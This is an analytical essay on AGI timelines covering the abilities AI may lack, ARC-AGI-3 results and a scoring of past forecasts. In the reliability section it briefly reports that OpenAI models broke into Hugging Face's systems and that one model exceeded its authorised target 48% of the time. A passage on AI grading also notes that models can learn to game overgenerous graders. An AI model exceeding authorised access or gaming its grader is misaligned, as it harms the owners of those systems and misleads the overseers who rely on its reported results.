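The jobs and productivity figures count against the claim that AI can already do most cognitive work cheaply and reliably with little reorganisation. If it could, firms would have a strong reason to use it far more than they do. The figures would become better evidence against AGI by 2028 if, in late 2027, new firms with the best models and no established routines still needed nearly as many office workers as their older competitors.

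## What abilities might AI still lack?

If AI has had little effect on the economy because it lacks important abilities, the date of AGI depends on what is missing and how soon developers can supply it. 80,000 Hours gives what Todd considers the strongest case against rapid progress. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks.
2. Most office jobs consist largely of other tasks, which are ill-defined, take a long time and depend on a lot of context.
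3. Skills that models learn on verifiable tasks carry over only weakly to the rest.
4. AI's progress on whole jobs will therefore lag well behind its progress in mathematics and programming.

People often leave the third step unstated, but the argument fails without it. Someone who accepts all four steps can still expect AI to be superhuman at mathematics. AI would remain a tool, and once it had taken over the verifiable work, revenue would stop growing and investors would stop funding further progress.

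### What makes a task easy to train on?

In a November 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy wrote that the best predictor of what AI will learn is verifiability, meaning whether results can be checked, because it determines how far a model can practise. The model must also be able to start again after each attempt and make a great many attempts.

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel named this second requirement "grindability". He uses it in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* to explain why AI was slow to learn to use ordinary websites. Anyone can check whether an order went through, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page, so developers have to build copies of such sites first. Nobody can build a copy of a court case or an election, and their results may take years to arrive.

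The example also shows that developers can avoid the problem when a copy is possible. By September, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn to do this. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, that nobody will build a training programme for every small task in every workplace, and that people are useful because they don't need one.

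### Do skills carry over?

The third premise is the weakest. OpenAI's o1 got better at legal reasoning even though OpenAI doesn't seem to have trained it on law. 80,000 Hours also reports that METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its collection. It adds that in a *New York Times* test in March 2026, most people preferred AI's writing to that of authors such as Cormac McCarthy.

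AI companies' spending suggests that there are limits to how well models carry over skills from one task to another. The companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. In December 2025 Patel argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job. One reply is that it is cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers, but not for skills specific to one company.

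Developers can also train models on work that is hard to check by having AI grade it. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, training now mixes verifiable rewards with rubrics (lists of criteria for a grader) and other tools. But a model may learn to get high grades without doing good work. A model trained against the Center for AI Safety's overgenerous grader, for example, would have learned to produce work that only looked good.

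The evidence suggests that AI's abilities in messier work are improving but lag behind its abilities in software. Even a short lag could matter for forecasts of AGI by 2028. If AI's time horizon on software tasks keeps doubling every four months, it will reach one month in August 2028. If messier work lags by more than four months, AI will not reach the same point there until 2029.

### Learning on the job

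AI might still lack *continual learning*, the ability to keep improving as it works. A new employee may take six months to become useful, and most of what they learn in that time is specific to the employer. A language model's parameters, by contrast, normally stay fixed after training. The model can learn during a session, because everything it has read or done so far stays in its *context*, the material it can refer to while working. That learning is lost when the session ends unless somebody saves notes. Patel (2025) gave the lack of continual learning as a reason that large companies were not using AI to transform their work.

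One answer is to make the context long enough to hold six months of experience, but this would take a lot of memory. By Patel's figures, Llama 3 70B, an older model, needs about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, about 35 million times the 0.075 bits per token that training stores in its parameters. An hour of video is about a million tokens, so a 40-hour week of it would take up nearly 13 terabytes. Text needs far less, and newer designs compress the context, but Patel doubts that an ever-growing memory can replace changes to the parameters.

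Changing the parameters after every session has the opposite problem, because training needs so much data. The programming tool Cursor has a model that learns from its users, but it learns only which edits they accept, and it uses over 400 million requests a day to do so. One employee's week of work provides far less data. New training can also overwrite old skills.

Patel describes a possible solution called *on-policy self-distillation*:

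1. A model works on a real project for a long session and learns from it in context.
2. A copy without that context attempts the same sort of problem.
3. Training adjusts the copy's parameters so that its predictions match those of the experienced model.

The method doesn't require anyone to score the result, and the copy gets feedback on every token instead of a single score at the end. But it can pass on only what the experienced model learned correctly.

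Researchers disagree about how fundamental the problem is. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, called it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" and expected that managing context better would make models seem to adapt rapidly by about 2027. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence. He has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, and considers the loss of old skills "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026).

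Patel has become more optimistic. In December 2025 he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Six months later he outlined a possible scenario in which, by the end of 2027, agents work alongside someone for a week and then pass what they learned to the underlying model. No company has yet shown a general model learning a whole job this way.

### Learning from few examples

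Patel estimates that models in training need about a million times as much data as people to learn the same thing, which makes them far less *sample efficient*. Reinforcement learning is especially inefficient. Every token gives a model something to learn from in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a model may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets a single bit of information, such as whether its answer was right.

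Patel cites an estimate by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's early reasoning models, that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would require about a million times as much computing power for reinforcement learning. Even if effective compute kept growing twelvefold a year, this increase would take more than five years. Progress in 2026 was much faster than the estimate suggests, at least in mathematics, where AI went from winning school competitions to solving famous open problems.

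Waste in training matters for skills that nobody has recorded and that take years of experience to acquire. A common reply is that it matters little, because a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so the important measure is how quickly the model learns within a session. This reasoning works for tasks with plenty of training data or those where the session itself contains enough information.

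### ARC-AGI-3, a gap that closed within months

François Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how well AI learns in unfamiliar situations. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain that an agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it what the squares represent, what the actions do or how to win. It has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it.

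The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the median for people who completed that level on their first try. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than that median. Most people would score much less because they fail some levels. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve every game means that at least two testers beat each one, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

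| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

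The earlier scores come from Zeng and colleagues, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The November scores on the standard setup come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Mowshowitz gave a slightly lower figure of 79% for Fable 5.2 in November.

Poor memory caused part of the early failure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

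To compare different companies' models on equal terms, ARC Prize uses a standard setup that lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on this setup, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. On an adapted setup that preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. For Astra, access to its earlier reasoning mattered far more than reasoning for longer.

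Other researchers raised scores by changing how a model plays. Zeng and colleagues left the models unchanged, but had them write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 played the public games first, and Fable 5 replayed those on which it scored below 80. Counting the better score for each game, the two models reached 99%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on a competition's public leaderboard, using an open model that Frieder had compressed to run on one processor. Frieder's agents saved confirmed rules, guesses they had rejected, and reusable scripts in files. For one submission, Frieder also trained the model further with reinforcement learning, but never on the test games.

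These results are strong evidence that models can learn something new from little experience within a session. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games. Developers closed the gap with better models and better memory, and as far as anyone outside the companies knows, they didn't need a new learning algorithm.

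But the games are much simpler than a job. Their rules never change, each has a definite goal, and an agent finds out within the session whether it has succeeded. It never has to remember what a customer said months earlier. Companies could also have trained their models on imitations of the public games, which would make the test games more familiar. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as AGI, and Faisal reports that its next test, due in early 2027, will require agents to come up with new ideas.

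The ability is also expensive and not yet widespread. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay for more than 1,000 human attempts at a game. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 2.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 5.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both smaller models released in October.

### Judgement in long, ill-defined projects

Many sceptics expect AI to have trouble with strategy, management and research direction for longer than with programming, because a year-long project gives only one final result, which depends on hundreds of decisions. Even if the project succeeds, it is hard to identify which decisions helped, and the year can't be repeated a thousand times to find out.

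Ord makes this argument about mathematics, where he sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of enquiry, even though it is starting to automate proof. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. This shows that AI can achieve a lot without good judgement about what to work on, but it still could not do a job that mainly requires such judgement.

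Researchers have only rough ways of measuring the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work. Wiblin (2026) describes simulated vending-machine businesses, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers this gap one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. METR found that models have improved at designing AI evaluations, which suggests that their judgement is improving too.

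### Understanding the physical world

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave an example of something language models would never learn: if someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. He thought this was so obvious that no text explained it, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not know it. Within months, GPT-3.5 could often say correctly what would happen to the object. GPT-4 could do so easily. LeCun now expects AGI in "several years", according to 80,000 Hours.

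His example failed because text contains more about the physical world than he thought. But describing what happens to an object is easier than handling one. Patel points out that people can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little training, so the machines are good enough for much useful work. The robots lack a program that learns as quickly as the person at the controls, so developers have to collect examples of folding laundry and picking up dishes in a thousand different homes.

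This gap matters to a forecast about cognitive work mainly because of jobs such as architecture and product design, where AI still makes mistakes about shape and space. TED-AI doesn't require robots that can do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

### Reliability

Karpathy's complaints in October 2025 were partly about reliability. In a podcast that Willison (2025) excerpted, he said that agents kept misunderstanding an unusual program he was writing because they remembered too well how people on the internet normally write such code. Two months later he was praising newer agents. This is good evidence that reliability can improve quickly in programming, but weaker evidence about other work, because his own rule about verifiability predicts the fastest progress in programming.

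Reliability also includes staying within instructions. In a test that OpenAI built after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. However, a model can pass a test designed around one incident and still misbehave in other ways.

Error rates have been falling for years under existing methods, so making AI reliable probably doesn't require a new idea, unlike making it able to learn on the job. But reliability still has to improve a lot, because some work requires success rates so high that nobody can yet measure them.

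### Could automated research supply what is missing?

In December 2025, Patel found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could discover the algorithm for AGI. By November 2026 he had changed his mind about AI research and expected superintelligence by 2030. He still says that AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job.

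He now thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics that AI excels at. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so they value a powerful new concept more than a long list of solved problems. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes a model better, which they can test by experiment. Trying thousands of ideas, most of them borrowed from neighbouring fields, could therefore be enormously valuable even if the researcher had little taste for theory.

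Cindy Wu objected that somebody must first turn vague aims into measures that a model can't cheat, and that this is most of the work of building AGI. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that several good measures of general ability already exist, such as how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods developed for one purpose often work for others. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, for example, but it also proved good at generating images. His answer is persuasive about learning algorithms, but less so about jobs that lack a good measure or the right data.

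Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, is the best-known opponent of the idea that research alone will close the gaps. According to Patel, Erdil argued in their November discussion with Kokotajlo that a software-driven intelligence explosion requires AI to keep finding ways to get more out of a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. These improvements must continue through many factors of ten before they run out. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that this will happen, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

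If he is right, AI has to improve along with the things it depends on, such as chip factories and experience from real workplaces, which take years to build up. This is why his median for full automation is 2040, even though he expects impressive progress before then. He expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

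Kokotajlo replies that automated researchers will find ways to learn from less data, so that present weaknesses "melt away relatively quickly". An experiment by Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, gives this some support. They compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in the data came from better filtering and from text generated by models. Automated researchers could do that work inside a data centre, but they could not produce records of how a particular hospital or law firm makes its decisions, and Erdil's argument is strongest for that kind of data.

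### How to price an unknown breakthrough

Continual learning is the missing ability most likely to require a new idea, though researchers already have candidates. Models could also gain it gradually. Genewein and colleagues find that gains in algorithmic efficiency have come largely from many small changes and less from breakthroughs like the transformer. Patel expects continual learning to arrive in stages, as in-context learning did after GPT-3.

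A forecaster who thinks something is missing can start from 80,000 Hours' estimates of how often AI gets a new driver of progress, such as reasoning models (every year or two), or an advance as fundamental as deep learning (about once a decade). If such ideas arrive at random, once every T years on average, the chance of at least one within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Developers also need time to turn an idea into a product. OpenAI announced the much stronger o3 three months after o1, but coding agents built on reasoning models took until early 2026 to become really useful. The table includes a year for this work, so researchers would have about one year to come up with the idea if AGI is to exist by the end of 2028.

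| Kind of idea | Arrives within two years | Arrives within one year | Arrives within one year if research goes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New driver, every 1.5 years | 74% | 49% | 74% |
| Fundamental advance, every 10 years | 18% | 10% | 18% |

These figures are on the high side, because a new fundamental advance may not be the one AGI needs. If AGI needed two separate advances, the chance of getting both within two years would be about 2%. But one advance might provide several of the missing abilities. Patel thinks continual learning and sample efficiency are closely connected, since a model that could learn from little data could learn from a week at work.

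Few people can be sure which kind of idea is missing, so forecasters need to weight the estimates by how likely they think each case is. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 40% chance that existing methods are enough, 40% that AGI needs one new driver, and 20% that it needs a fundamental advance. The chance that the necessary ideas arrive by the end of 2028 is then 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.49 + 0.2 × 0.10, or about 62%. A forecaster who would otherwise have given AGI a 50% chance by then should lower it to about 31%, or to about 5% if certain that a fundamental advance is missing.

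The forecast of TED-AI before 2028 leaves much less time to find a missing idea. Only 13 months remain, and development would take a year, so someone would have to find the idea within about a month. With the same weights, the chance of having the necessary ideas falls to about 42%, almost all of it from the case in which existing methods are enough. Anyone who puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 much higher than that must think nothing important is missing, a company already has the idea and hasn't announced it, or automated research will shorten the whole process to a few months.

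## How accurate have past forecasts been?

People who thought AI research had no important gaps left have been badly wrong before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but this did not happen until 1997.

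Simon's failure is weaker evidence against today's forecasts than it seems. Every AGI forecast whose date has passed was too early, but this would be true whether AGI were two years away or two hundred. Simon also had no measured trend to extend. His reasoning is more of a warning than his missed date. He had co-written a program that proved theorems in logic, and he seems to have assumed that machines that could do this would soon do everything else. Inferring from AI's results in mathematics that it will soon run a sales team could be the same mistake.

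Many recent forecasters named a number and a date, so researchers can score them.

### Experts expected too little of AI on tests

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on the four AI benchmarks.

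| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

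The forecasters were too optimistic about some new technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts, and individuals in both groups were no more accurate than a simple program that extended the current trend.

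Sarma and colleagues describe similar results from contests that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and still did in the second year, by which time machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

The LEAP panel's record on benchmarks isn't much better. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. When the panel first forecast scores on it in 2025, the best AI score was 19%. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, only 23% of the experts expected AI to reach 90% by the end of 2030. Todd reports that AI reached 94% in September 2026.

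Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most, but he forecast only 32% for the end of 2026. He blames his low forecast on assuming that progress would fall partway back to its pace before 2024, and on thinking about scores in percentage points instead of doublings. He allowed 16 months for the score to rise from 19% to 32%, which is less than one doubling. The score had doubled to 40% by the end of 2025.

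Some forecasts were closer than they first appear. In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that AI would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, compared with the roughly two forecast for 2026. Earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them, though no single model had solved more than one.

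The panel's forecast for METR's 80% time horizon also looked too low at first. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. But the best models were still at about three hours in September, so the experts may turn out to be close. Todd predicted six hours and thinks he is on track. Reaching six hours would take another doubling in the last few months of the year.

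The panel's forecast for eight-hour tasks is more likely to be too slow. The median expert expects AI to complete them 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects this by 2028. If the length of tasks AI can complete at that rate doubles every four months from September's level, it will reach eight hours around March 2027.

### A famous mathematics problem, 28 years early

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's models solved such a problem in September 2026. There had been signs that this was coming, such as in May, when an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős (Fortune, 2026).

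The LEAP panel was also pessimistic, giving about a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040, but its question was stricter. Dan Mayland explains in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that a solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, has accepted it. The institute waits at least two years after publication. Mayland gave 2% for 2027, mostly because of this rule, and 40% for 2030.

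A solution from September 2026 can't count before late 2028. The institute took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar wait would make the panel's answer for 2030 "no" as well. Todd calls his forecast of a 7% chance by December 2027 "woefully off", but it will probably score well if he was answering the panel's question.

Demis Hassabis came much closer than the researchers. At the beginning of 2025 he said that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize problem, which meant mid-2026. A rival company solved one first, but his date was off by only a few months. Mayland gave this remark more weight than anything else in his forecast, and was surprised that other panellists hadn't done the same. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also predicted the breakthroughs in mathematics, and the AI critic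 Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

### Forecasters who got 2025 roughly right

People who follow AI closely predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The starting values for the benchmarks include scores from OpenAI's o3 model, which came out while the survey was open.

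| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
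| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and too optimistic about SWE-bench. Their largest error was on revenue, which they underestimated. The starting figure they saw was partly out of date, but that explains only some of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, far below the result.

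Older forecasts show that people can also be too optimistic. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed Metaculus users' forecasts on 69 questions about AI. Prieto found that when a forecast was too high, it was usually far too high, with the result falling below the level that forecasters had thought 90% likely to be exceeded.

Researchers who answered a 2016 survey about AI milestones seem to have been well calibrated, meaning that events they called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. But readers of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* disagreed about which milestones AI had met. One disputed milestone was writing good Python code, which AI could do, but perhaps not with the kind of neural network that the question required.

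### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

*AI 2027* contained many checkable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to its scenario. A pace of 100% means that the quantity moved as fast as in the scenario, and 50% means half as fast.

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, overall progress was estimated at about 65% of the scenario's pace. More data raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%. Dividing the time between April 2025 and each scenario date by one of these paces gives the delay from April 2025 that the pace implies.

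| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | Early 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

These dates assume that the pace stays the same. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved their adjusted dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. METR has since found that progress at Anthropic is speeding up, which would move the dates earlier.

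The overall figure combines very different results. *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Revenue grew faster than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company making $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic's annual revenue was about $65 billion.

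Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts and could have done so generously, since they chose which predictions to count and how to average them. Averaging by category put progress at 58–66% of the predicted pace, while averaging individual predictions gave 75% or 84%, depending on the type of average. They could also compare METR's time horizon with two different curves, because the graph they originally published contained an error. Progress on this measure was at 104% of the pace of a typical curve from their model, but 66% of the pace of the published curve.

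Some verdicts are subjective. The scenario described coding agents that take instructions through workplace chat programs and make large changes on their own. Lifland and Kokotajlo counted this as correct in spirit, though they didn't think people used chat programs this way especially often, and a stricter grader might have given it half a point.

On the other hand, the graders chose the lower overall figure when they could have defended a higher one, and they published every verdict in a spreadsheet so that others can dispute it. The larger problem is that the graded predictions mostly continue trends that were already visible when the scenario came out. The scenario's most unusual claim, that AI will take over AI research and reach superintelligence within about a year, remains untested.

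### Predictions that came too early

Some of the best-known predictions about AI have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September, four of them as misses. The exception was AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate is a poor guide to forecasts in general. Whether a forecast counts as correct also depends on its exact wording.

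In December 2024, Elon Musk wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would "superset" the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, which implies an AI with every mental ability a person has. In early 2026, the best AI agent could complete only about 4% of freelance projects acceptably, so his forecast was wrong on almost any reading, though he had not stated it as a certainty.

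Speaking to the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that within three to six months AI would write 90% of code, and that within a year it might write nearly all of it (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). By October 2025 he was saying that AI wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic, so the first prediction was roughly right for his own company. But he had not limited it to Anthropic, and it was wrong for the industry as a whole. Microsoft, for example, said that year that AI wrote only about 30% of its code.

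In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. His advice was bad. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and hospitals still don't have enough. But AI Forecast Ledger checked whether AI had displaced radiologists, while Hinton predicted that it would outperform them. Growth in the workforce doesn't show how accurately AI reads scans.

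AI Forecast Ledger also marks Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as missed. That verdict is debatable, because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025, which suggests that companies were using it for real work.

Repeated predictions are easier to judge. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. The commenter adds that in 2023 Amodei said something like AGI was two to three years away, and that he gave the same estimate 20 months later. When a predicted date keeps moving back, that is a good reason to distrust the person giving it, but it doesn't show that the technology isn't improving.

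### Have people overestimated AI's effect on work?

The evidence suggests that most experts and superforecasters underestimate how well AI will score on tests. Several famous predictions overestimated its effect on jobs, but this was less true of forecasters in general. Todd and most of the LEAP panel correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

Revenue forecasts don't fit the common view either, because they missed in both directions. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's median for the leading companies was $225 billion, which looks far too high after the slowdown in the autumn, even though he had underestimated progress in mathematics.

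Forecasts of the share of working time in which people use AI are harder to judge because the starting value was later revised. The LEAP panel had seen an estimate of 2%, which the researchers who produced it later raised to about 4.1% for November 2024. Todd says that most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025 and that the result was 5.7%, so they seem to have underestimated AI again. But if the 5.7% comes from the same series, use grew by about 40% in a year, while forecasters who started from 2% had expected it to double. They would then have underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth.

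Epoch AI cites Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI is becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey results largely support him, with revenue as the main exception. AI is evidently useful enough for customers to buy long before it can replace the people who use it.

### What a benchmark record is worth for predicting AGI

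Most of the recent misses aren't independent. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the Olympiad and the Millennium Prize problem all involve mathematics or programming, where reinforcement learning works best. A forecaster who underestimated reasoning models would have been wrong about all four for the same reason. The record is therefore strong evidence that many experts underestimated AI on tasks with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence that they underestimated it on other tasks.

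Accuracy on short-term questions hasn't shown whose long-term views to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how dangerous they thought the coming century would be.

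How much a forecaster should learn from a surprising score depends on why that person expected AGI to take a long time. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × P(score if AGI arrives by 2028) / P(score if it doesn't)

Suppose two people each gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, which is the same as odds of 0.25. Both thought a 94% score on FrontierMath in 2026 would be 90% likely if AGI were that close. (All these probabilities are invented.) The first person expected AI to improve slowly at everything, and thought the score would be only 20% likely if AGI were further off. The score therefore multiplies this person's odds by 4.5 (90% divided by 20%), which raises the forecast to 53%. The second person expected high test scores anyway but thought they would carry over poorly to real jobs, and so thought the score would be 60% likely even if AGI were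 further off. This person's odds are multiplied by 1.5, which raises the forecast to 27%.

AI's success on benchmarks is only weak evidence against Ege Erdil's long timelines, because they depend little on slow benchmark progress. It is much stronger evidence against the timelines of LEAP panellists who expected late AGI, if they did so because they expected slow progress on benchmarks.

There is much less evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of AGI itself. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 follow-up survey of people who had answered the 2016 survey. The group's median date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. GPT-3 came out the following year, and later surveys gave much earlier dates. If these newer answers are more accurate, the experts had moved in the wrong direction just before the period of fastest progress.

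Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect within six months takes one to three times that long. If the same ratio applied to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, AGI would arrive two to nine years after October 2026, between late 2028 and late 2035. Nobody knows whether the ratio applies, because AGI requires many abilities that no six-month prediction has covered.

The 2022 tournament included one question about AGI, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Each group had given AI about the same odds of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025.
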